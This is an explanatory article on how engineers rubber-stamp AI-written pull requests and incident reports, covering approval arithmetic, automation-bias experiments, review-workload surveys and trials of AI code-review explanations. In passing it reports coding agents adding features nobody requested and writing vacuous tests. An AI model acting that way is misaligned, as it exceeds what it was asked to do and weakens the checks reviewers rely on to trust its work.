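# Rubber-stamping of machine-written pull requests and incident reports in engineering teams

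## What an approval is supposed to tell you

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of it. An incident report, which many teams call a postmortem, is a written account of what happened in an outage or other failure, why it happened, and what the team will do about it. Code changes and incident reports both normally go to a second person, and both end in some form of approval. People who were not there rely on that approval later, such as an auditor or an engineer trying to work out which change broke the payment page.

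AI systems now produce much of what approvers read. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) observes that coding agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and edit the code, can write entire pull requests. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes tools that inspect alerts, form hypotheses about a failure, compare it with recent releases and even apply the fix. People often approve such work without checking it, a habit known as rubber-stamping. What is lost when they do depends on what the approval was for.

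### From author to merge

A pull request is a proposed code change, with a description, that others examine before the author merges it into the shared code. In the usual process, as Google describes it, the author edits a private copy and uploads a snapshot to a review tool, which displays the differences between old and new code. Automated checks may add comments, and the author can read through the change alone before sending it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises and uploads again, and this repeats until a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". By default, the author needs only one LGTM to commit the change, after settling any open comments.

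According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, and approval signals that the change is ready to merge.

At Google, an LGTM means that another engineer has checked that the code does what its author claims, and could understand it. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the code, and from someone qualified to judge whether it follows the conventions of its programming language. One person usually covers all of this, and an author who owns the code and has the language qualification needs only the LGTM. When the approvals come from different people, the owner can consider whether the team wants to maintain the code for years and leave the individual lines to the first reviewer. So a second approval doesn't necessarily mean that a second person read the code closely.

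### From outage to follow-up

Practice varies more for incident reports, but a common pattern starts with an alert or a customer complaint that reveals the outage. The engineers on call look through graphs and logs, while an incident commander coordinates them and keeps managers and customer support informed. The team focuses on restoring service first and can explain the outage later.

Once the system is running again, one of the responders drafts the incident report from chat messages, logs and memory. It normally contains a timeline, the harm to users, the causes and a list of repairs. The team then holds a review meeting, where the people involved correct the timeline and argue about the causes. Someone signs off on the report, and the team adds the repairs to its usual work queue, ideally each with an owner and a date.

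A failing test can expose a false claim about what a code change does, but engineers can seldom rerun an outage to check an incident report. If the report is wrong about the cause and nobody in the meeting objects, the error may stay hidden until the same failure happens again.

### What each review is for

Code review began as a way to find defects. Michael Fagan formalised it in 1976 as the code inspection, a meeting in which a group went through code line by line. Inspections found bugs but took so much time that most organisations moved to the lighter, tool-based form described above.

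Finding defects is still the top reason people give for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft for their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% of each group ranked it first. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors such as a missed corner case. Five comments were about security. The largest group, at 29%, was improvements to readability and style.

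According to the interviews, the reviewers' main difficulty was understanding why the author had made a change. Respondents said that finding defects required more understanding than anything else they did in review. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught", even though these reviewers were checking the work of colleagues they could walk over and ask.

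Review has other uses, and some teams value them more. *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019), also about Microsoft, lists knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of code among the reasons engineers gave. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on an interview with the early Google employee who introduced review there, mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand rather than to find bugs. An approval also assigns responsibility by putting a second name on the change.

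Learning matters more in reviewing incident reports than in reviewing code. The outage has already happened, so the review is useful only if the team understands the system better afterwards or repairs something. Kalache points out that responders develop a feel for how their systems behave and fail by working on routine incidents. If a team signs a report nobody has thought about, the repairs may still get done, but the team doesn't learn from the incident. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a sound code change without reading it, no bug ships, but at most one person knows how that code works.

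### What an approval is worth

Rubber-stamping means approving a document when the approval hardly depends on whether the document is sound. If a reviewer would have approved a change whether it was sound or defective, the approval doesn't help you tell which it was. This definition doesn't depend on how long the reviewer took or how they felt about the review.

Some arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose that 10% of the changes a team submits are defective, and that reviewers approve 98% of the sound ones. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.) Write *d* for the share of changes that are defective, *c* for the share of defective changes that reviewers catch, and *a* for the share of sound changes they approve. The defective share among approved changes is then

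*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*a*].

For 1,000 submitted changes, of which 100 are defective, this gives:

| Reviewers catch | Defective changes approved | Sound changes approved | Defective share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of defects | 40 | 882 | 4.3% |
| 10% of defects | 90 | 882 | 9.3% |
| 2% of defects | 98 | 882 | 10.0% |
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

Reviewers who catch 60% of defects cut the defective share of approved work by more than half. If they catch only 10%, review is barely better than no review, but it still takes reviewers' time and delays the work.

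The reviewers in the third row reject 2% of defective changes and 2% of sound ones, so their approval provides no evidence that a change is sound. A reviewer who occasionally objects, perhaps about formatting, can therefore still be a rubber stamp.

The slide is also hard to notice from outside. Between the first row and the second, the overall approval rate rises from 92.2% to 97.2%. A manager watching that figure would see a team getting along slightly better, while the number of defective changes approved more than doubled. You also can't determine the catch rate from a single approval. You need many decisions on changes that someone independently knows to be sound or defective.

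### Silent approvals before AI

All of this can happen when the author is human. Agarwal and colleagues say AI-authored pull requests became a real concern in 2025, and figures on cursory review predate that.

The most quoted figure is that reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. It comes from *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024), presented at ICSME, a software maintenance conference. A "smell" is programmers' slang for a surface sign of deeper trouble, and the LGTM smell is a superficial review. Because software cannot easily detect superficiality, the researchers sampled pull requests from five large projects and split them into those with review comments and those without, which made up the 64.7%.

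They then examined reviews by hand and found the LGTM smell 3.5 times as often in the comment-free group. Comment-free pull requests also tended to have more late commits, which the author makes after the reviewer has approved, so the approval applies to an earlier version of the code. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often the team reopened the associated issue. If silent approvals were letting through many bad fixes, one would expect more reopened issues in the comment-free group. Reopened issues are a coarse measure, though, since a bug found a month later may get a new ticket.

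Graphite, which sells code review tools, reported a similar figure in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*, using pull requests by active developers from January 2023 onwards. Reviewers had approved 46% with no comment and another 19% with fewer than three words of review text, typically "LGTM" or a thumbs-up. The 65% total is close to the academic 64.7% only by coincidence, because the academic figure counts only pull requests with no comments. Graphite's equivalent is 46%, so the baseline depends on whose pull requests are counted. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured the share of merged human-written pull requests that no human had reviewed, which stayed at about 14%.

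Neither the 64.7% figure nor the ratio of 3.5 gives the share of careless approvals. The ratio would be 3.5 if 4% of commented reviews and 14% of silent ones were superficial, but also if the shares were 20% and 70%. Reviewers can also have several good reasons for not commenting.

The simplest explanation for an approval without comments is that the change was fine. In the example above, nine changes in ten are sound, and a careful reviewer might have nothing to add to most of them, particularly if they are small. Reviewers also discuss changes outside the written review, so the most thorough review a change gets may leave no written record. Bacchelli and Bird reported that reviewers went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time, and *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* found that engineers took contentious matters to a call or a whiteboard because the issue might reflect badly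 on someone.

An approval can also reflect trust in the author. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss criticises empty approvals severely but defends the reviewer who approves a trusted colleague's small tidy-up with little scrutiny, because scepticism is scarce and should go where it is most useful. Voss's complaint is that a close reading, a quick click and an automatic merge that no person looked at can all look the same in the project's history.

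Comments are also poor evidence that a review was careful. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird of seeing quite a few reviews in which someone had commented on formatting but missed a security problem. Still, participation in review does seem to matter in the aggregate. Doğan's survey of earlier research cites a study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, in which changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release. That is a correlation, and neglected parts of a project may have both few reviewers and many bugs.

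### What changes when a machine did the work

Psychologists studied people whose job is to check a machine long before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller in an industrial plant because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. She called this "an impossible task". Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and she expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log wouldn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

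Researchers now call this reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right *automation complacency*. A long run of good pull requests plausibly makes a reviewer less attentive, much as a quiet control panel does an operator. The analogy is imperfect because a pull request doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can spend hours on it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two errors that it produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. A reviewer who skips a file because the AI summary doesn't mention it risks an error of omission. A reviewer who accepts the summary's claim that a change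 "only renames variables", when the altered logic is visible a few lines below, commits an error of commission. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects that depend largely on where people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as novices.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, 100 events in all. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong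 instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in its accuracy doesn't obviously explain why they followed it. Those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it. The harm was concentrated in the few cases where the aid was wrong, which are the cases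 a reviewer is there to catch.

Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error, and telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect. Teaching them about the two errors beforehand helped somewhat. It reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. These results are discouraging for any team that hopes to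 fix its reviews by requiring a second approval or adding a reminder to the form. Checking was also easier for the students, because a gauge that was always right sat a few centimetres from the bad advice. A reviewer usually has to run the code or read the logs to find the equivalent.

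## Why reviewers stop checking

Code reviewers face a growing queue, unlike the students in Skitka's simulator, who always had the same number of gauges to watch. Engineers who write about rubber-stamping usually start with that queue. Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used thousands of such accounts to build a causal theory of how coding agents change review.

The researchers collected 38,709 articles, blog posts and Reddit threads, and had a language model label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100. Three copies of the model read every passage, one told to be neutral, one to look for harm from AI and one to look for benefit. The researchers then worked out the causes and effects largely by hand. The resulting theory has 26 constructs, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them, each a claim that more of one construct produces more or less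 of another.

Agarwal's team settled on a direction for 64 of the relationships. The other three are contested: whether fully automated review helps or harms code quality, whether it helps or harms security, and whether a review policy shortens or lengthens the wait for approval. The pressures below are all among the 64, but they aren't established, because the team tested none of the relationships and calls its theory proposed rather than validated. The theory records what practitioners argue. Early adopters and vendors are over-represented in its sources, and language models may have written some of the documents.

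For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 at a multinational software company. Respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived said whether various problems had become more or less frequent since.

| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
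|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| They lacked the author's reasoning | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

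The shift is statistically significant in every row except the one about the author's reasoning. These are recollections from one company, so they can support a link in the theory but can't prove causation.

### More code, the same hours

Review used to keep pace with coding, according to Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents have reversed that. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of pull requests per developer per month, which Meta calls diffs, rose by 51% in a year. They attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Over the same year, the significant lines of code in each diff that a human merged rose by 105.9%. Multiplying the two gives

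1.51 × 2.059 ≈ 3.11,

or about 3.1 times as many lines per developer.

Suppose a team used to produce 10,000 lines of code a month and its reviewers read 300 lines an hour, so reading everything took 33 hours. At Meta's rate of growth, the team now produces 31,100 lines a month, which take 104 hours to read. If the reviewers still have only 33 hours, they must read more than 900 lines an hour or give proper attention to only about a third of the code. At a different reading speed the hours would change, but reading everything would still take about three times as long as before.

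The product is rough because the figure for size covers only diffs that humans merged, and a few enormous changes can raise lines per diff without altering the typical diff much. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, and Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by DX, a company that studies developer productivity.

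Teams could spend more hours on review, but few developers want to. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on it, or under three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent in Newman's survey already reported six to ten hours. According to the Carnegie Mellon theory, shifting time from coding to reviewing also lowers motivation, so developers may be less careful in the extra hours. A team can instead decide that no human will read certain changes, as Meta did with some that its software rated low-risk. If a team neither adds review time nor exempts changes from human review, its reviewers skim to keep up.

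Engineering managers have noticed the shortage of review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has an interest in these results, though Meta's figures are consistent with them.

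### Code that looks right

When there is too much to read, reviewers need some idea of where to look, and untidy code used to be a useful warning. AI-written code is usually neat and idiomatic whether or not it is correct, a quality that Agarwal's team calls *surface plausibility*. They theorize that reviewers pay less attention when code looks professional, and that defects in tidy code are harder to spot even for someone who is paying attention.

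One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke part of how people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, cites eye-tracking evidence that people look less at AI-generated code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automated checks on individual pieces of a program. That assumption is riskier when an agent also wrote the tests, which Newman's interviewees complained could be vacuous.

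Reviewers can also rely less on the author's name. They used to read less closely when they knew that a colleague's code normally worked. Now they often can't tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or even read, and one interviewee felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Because machine-written changes also look plausible, reviewers have fewer ways to decide which ones to read closely, even as the number of changes grows.

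### Nobody to ask

The reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study could at least ask an author why they had made a change. The person who submits an AI-written pull request may not know the reason. An interviewee in Newman's study described asking an author about a choice in the code and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

In the theory, lost intent is the *opacity* of AI-written code, and it affects a review in three ways. The reviewer takes longer, because they must reconstruct what the code was meant to do. They catch less even at full effort, because they have no stated purpose to judge the code against. They also become less willing to try, because there may be no intent behind the code to recover. For example, agents sometimes add features nobody requested, and one interviewee often asked authors whether they had meant to include something and was told they hadn't.

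The survey supports only part of this. Reviewers more often dealt with authors who couldn't explain a change, but descriptions lacked the context they needed less often. They reported no clear difference in how often they lacked the author's reasoning. One likely explanation is that agents write a description for every change, including many that would once have had none. Interviewees said these descriptions often left out why the author made the change. A reviewer may therefore have more to read but still have nobody who can answer questions about the change.

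### Tired reviewers and unfamiliar code

Among Newman's respondents, 56% agreed that review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line.

Reviewing has also become less rewarding. Experienced engineers used to teach through their comments, but 62% of survey respondents said that review now felt less like mentoring. When the author just pastes a comment into an agent, the reviewer hasn't taught anyone. One interviewee complained of blocking a change and then receiving a very similar one a month later. Survey respondents overall, however, reported seeing repeated mistakes slightly less often than before. Newman's team suggests that people with heavy review loads, like most of the interviewees, may see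 more of this problem.

Reviewers who skim also learn less about the system. *Comprehension debt* is the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. In the theory, shallow review and lost intent both increase the debt, which makes later reviews harder because the reviewer knows less about how the surrounding code should behave. A heavy load leads to shallow reviews, which add to the debt, so the next change needs more time than the reviewer has and gets a shallow review too.

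As AI tools take over small corrections, reviewers concentrate on design and purpose, and 71% of Newman's respondents said their own reviews had shifted that way. The theory predicts that comprehension debt will grow even when such reviews are thorough, since a person can judge a design sound without learning how the code behaves. Similarly, only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. But 43% of Newman's respondents agreed that review had become less useful for understanding the codebase and 38% disagreed, so this part of the theory remains doubtful.

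Reviewers' skill changes more slowly. People learn to review by writing code, by reviewing closely and by receiving close reviews of their own work. Agents reduce the first kind of practice, and skimming reduces the other two. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer" for everyone who supervises AI agents. They cite studies of automation in other fields in which people lost both skill and vigilance. They also warn of a loop in which developers train new models on feedback from overseers who have stopped looking closely. However, theirs is a position paper, and neither they nor Agarwal's team measured code reviewers' skill over time.

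The theory doesn't cover incident reports, but comprehension debt plausibly affects them too. An engineer who approved payment code without understanding it has little basis for questioning a draft report on why payments failed.

### What teams reward

A careful review keeps the author waiting and interrupts the reviewer's own work, while a missed defect causes problems later and may affect someone else. Approving quickly is therefore an easy favour to do for a colleague. One of Newman's interviewees said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others said that performance reviews gave more weight to counts, such as merging three pull requests a week, and that managers planned around how fast AI writes code without allowing time to review it.

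*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company that made the number of merged pull requests an official goal. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double that number within a year. The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

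The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share covered by automated reviewers rose to 84%. The company judged success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected none of these changes.

The target may not have caused the change in reviewing, since AI use spread through the company at the same time. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, so the thinner reviews did not lead to a visible jump in bad code. He et al. warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

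### Everyone's job

Some of the students in Skitka's study felt that the automated aid had taken over the monitoring. In a pull request, the author can also count on the reviewer to find problems, and the reviewer can assume that the author or an AI review tool has already looked for them. An interviewee told Newman's team that authors push out what the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". In the part of the survey about AI review, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

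LeadDev asked who is accountable for a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. The second figure may be low partly because a human approver has very little to do in this scenario, so it's weak evidence about ordinary approvals. The responses do show that people who work with these tools disagree about who is accountable.

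Reviewers can also feel less accountable to one another. In the interviews for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability among human reviewers as shared by the team, but felt they answered mainly to their own standards when they dealt with feedback from a language model. They may keep to those standards, but no colleague is there to notice if they don't. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) raises the related concern that human developers will remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code. One possible remedy in Agarwal's theory is to assign responsibility explicitly. A practitioner in Agarwal's sample argued that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

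### Distrust in words and in practice

Some reviewers respond to AI-written code by reading it more carefully. According to the theory, scepticism makes people look more closely, catch more and work more slowly. The theory also holds that polished code reduces scepticism, while seeing an agent produce different results from one run to the next increases it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said they didn't reject AI-authored pull requests outright but wanted signs that a person understood the work and had tested it. Without such signs, they said they checked more strictly, postponed the review or passed it to someone else.

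The records in He's study partly support this. After the target was announced, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests from the same month, adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Yet across the company, the share of pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

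These results are compatible because reviewers can be warier of AI-authored changes than of others while reading everything less closely. By the end of the study, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried an AI label, so reviewers could no longer make time for them by hurrying through the rest.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, also reports a decline in review comments. By June 2026, the rate of human comments had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on those without. The share of pull requests without traceable AI use that received any review stayed at about 80%, so reviewers were still reviewing them but writing less. Because comments fell in both groups, overload seems a better explanation than special trust in AI, although some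 pull requests in the second group probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

Part of the fall may come from the measure itself, because the study counts comments per thousand lines. If changes double in length, as they did at Meta, and reviewers write as many comments on each one as before, the rate halves even if reviewers put the same effort into each change, though each line then gets less attention.

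Other evidence is mixed on whether oversight is weakening. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' work. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, a vendor, in which pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. But in Agarwal's own data from public projects, the unreviewed share of agents' changes fell.

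A team can have a person review every change and still get little scrutiny. In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 11% said they were mostly checking that the code runs and passes its tests.

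## What experiments show about reviewing with an AI's account in hand

Experiments can isolate the effect of an AI's comments by giving similar people the same code with and without the comments. In company records, that effect can't be separated from the effects of workload, deadlines and merge targets.

### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such an experiment with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, who had programmed for 11 years on average. Each reviewed up to three Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. They avoided immediately obvious bugs, such as crashes.

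Some reviews started from scratch. Others started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments the developer could keep, change or delete. The rest started from a review that listed every planted problem. To simulate a much better tool than any then available, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had GPT-4 reword it and told the developers that a machine had produced it. They analysed 24 reviews from each of the three conditions.

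| Per review | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

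Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and GPT-4's other findings 1.6.

The supplied review also changed where people looked. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total when they reviewed without AI, and on 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. A typical review covered about as many lines in either condition, so the total was lower because developers converged on the same places. If two colleagues start from the same AI review, the second is therefore less likely to notice something the first missed.

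GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers without them found about 50%. If a person and a machine found problems independently, the two together should find about

1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 71%.

The developers who had GPT-4's review still reported only 50%. Overlap could explain some of the shortfall, because both developers and GPT-4 find the easy problems. But the developers also contributed fewer issues of their own, with 4.7 per review after subtracting those they kept from GPT-4's review, compared with 7.7 for developers who started from nothing.

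This was a small experiment. The estimated odds of reporting a planted problem were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the standard error is so large that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled those odds. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant either, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as errors. The evidence that the AI review didn't save much time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed people down. The programs were also short and self-contained, unlike most of what a team reviews.

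The model is also old. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) found in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* that the related GPT-4 Turbo spotted only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests. By contrast, the best agent that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 71.9% of known bugs in public projects. A developer who starts with a review from such an agent will report more serious problems just by keeping what it contains.

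The condition with the complete review is the best guide to how stronger tools would affect reviewing. The developers kept everything in that review but took as long as those with GPT-4's review, since they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Similarly, in the survey by Newman and colleagues, reviewers who used AI for reviewing did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. The complete review missed none of the planted bugs, so this condition doesn't show how people treat bugs that a strong tool misses. If reviewers keep looking mainly at the code the tool flags, they won't find many of those bugs.

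The AI's comments seem to matter more than knowing that an AI was involved. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, randomly labelled with the author's job title (junior or very senior) and whether the author had used AI. The job title biased people's ratings, but the AI label didn't. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking and found that reviewers took longer when code was labelled as AI-generated but didn't examine it more closely.

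### What explanations do to trust

An AI reviewer can also recommend accepting or rejecting a change and explain why. An explanation is useful if it gives people *calibrated* trust, meaning they rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But an explanation can also make them trust the AI more whether or not it is right.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people online, about half of them developers. Each participant accepted or rejected nine real pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms, all with fewer than 55 changed lines, and gave a reason for each decision. GPT-4o had already reviewed all nine. Participants saw only its verdict for three of them, its verdict and comments for another three, and its verdict, comments and a detailed explanation attached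 to highlighted lines of code for the last three. After each set of three, they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

| What participants saw | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Agreed with the AI | Mean time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 s |
| Verdict and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 s |
| Verdict, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 s |

Only two of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the AI more when they saw detailed explanations, and agreed with it more often when they saw its comments, than when they saw only its verdict.

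So explanations raised trust, but the experiment can't show whether they made that trust more accurate. GPT-4o's verdict matched the project's real decision in all nine cases, so a participant who always followed it would have got every one right.

The lower agreement when explanations were detailed might still be a good sign. All the participants' written doubts about the AI's reasoning came from this condition. One person accepted a change that GPT-4o recommended rejecting, because the model's argument seemed to contradict its verdict. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives reviewers more to object to, which would be valuable when the AI is wrong. Here the AI was right, so objecting only lowered people's accuracy. A programming mistake also paired some pull requests with some conditions too often, so part of the pattern may come from the pull requests themselves.

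In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written assertions about the results. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. Some of the assertions were wrong, and the programmers had to judge whether each one was correct, assuming the function itself was. Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them, and some of these comments were inaccurate or incomplete.

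The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 for both. The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, where 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% the incorrect one.

Suppose that 10% of the assertions a team receives are wrong, and its reviewers perform like these programmers. They would accept 51% of the wrong assertions and 73.9% of the right ones, so the wrong share among accepted assertions would be

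0.10 × 0.51 / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.739) ≈ 7.1%.

The team would have cut its errors from 10% to 7.1% at the price of turning away a quarter of the good assertions.

The explanatory comments didn't help overall, even when they were accurate. People who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions judged less accurately than people who read complete comments, and felt more confident (4.25 out of 5) than people who had no comment (3.99). A pull request description that leaves out one effect of a change could plausibly mislead a reviewer in the same way.

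The programmers may have accepted wrong assertions because wrong logic is harder to recognise than right logic, whoever wrote it, rather than because they deferred to the AI. Kaufman and Murali had no human-written assertions for comparison, so they could not test this. Catching a wrong assertion did take longer, at 123 seconds on average compared with 97 for accepting one.

### When the advice is wrong

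Medical researchers have tested what happens when the machine is wrong more directly, by giving clinicians bad advice on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

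| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

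Training in AI use doesn't necessarily protect people from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with such training could choose to consult a language model. Some received advice with deliberate errors, and others received error-free advice. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. For the single most likely diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. Both groups had an AI to consult, so these gaps measure the effect of flawed advice compared with error-free advice and don't show that physicians would have done better without AI.

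The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved people's decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

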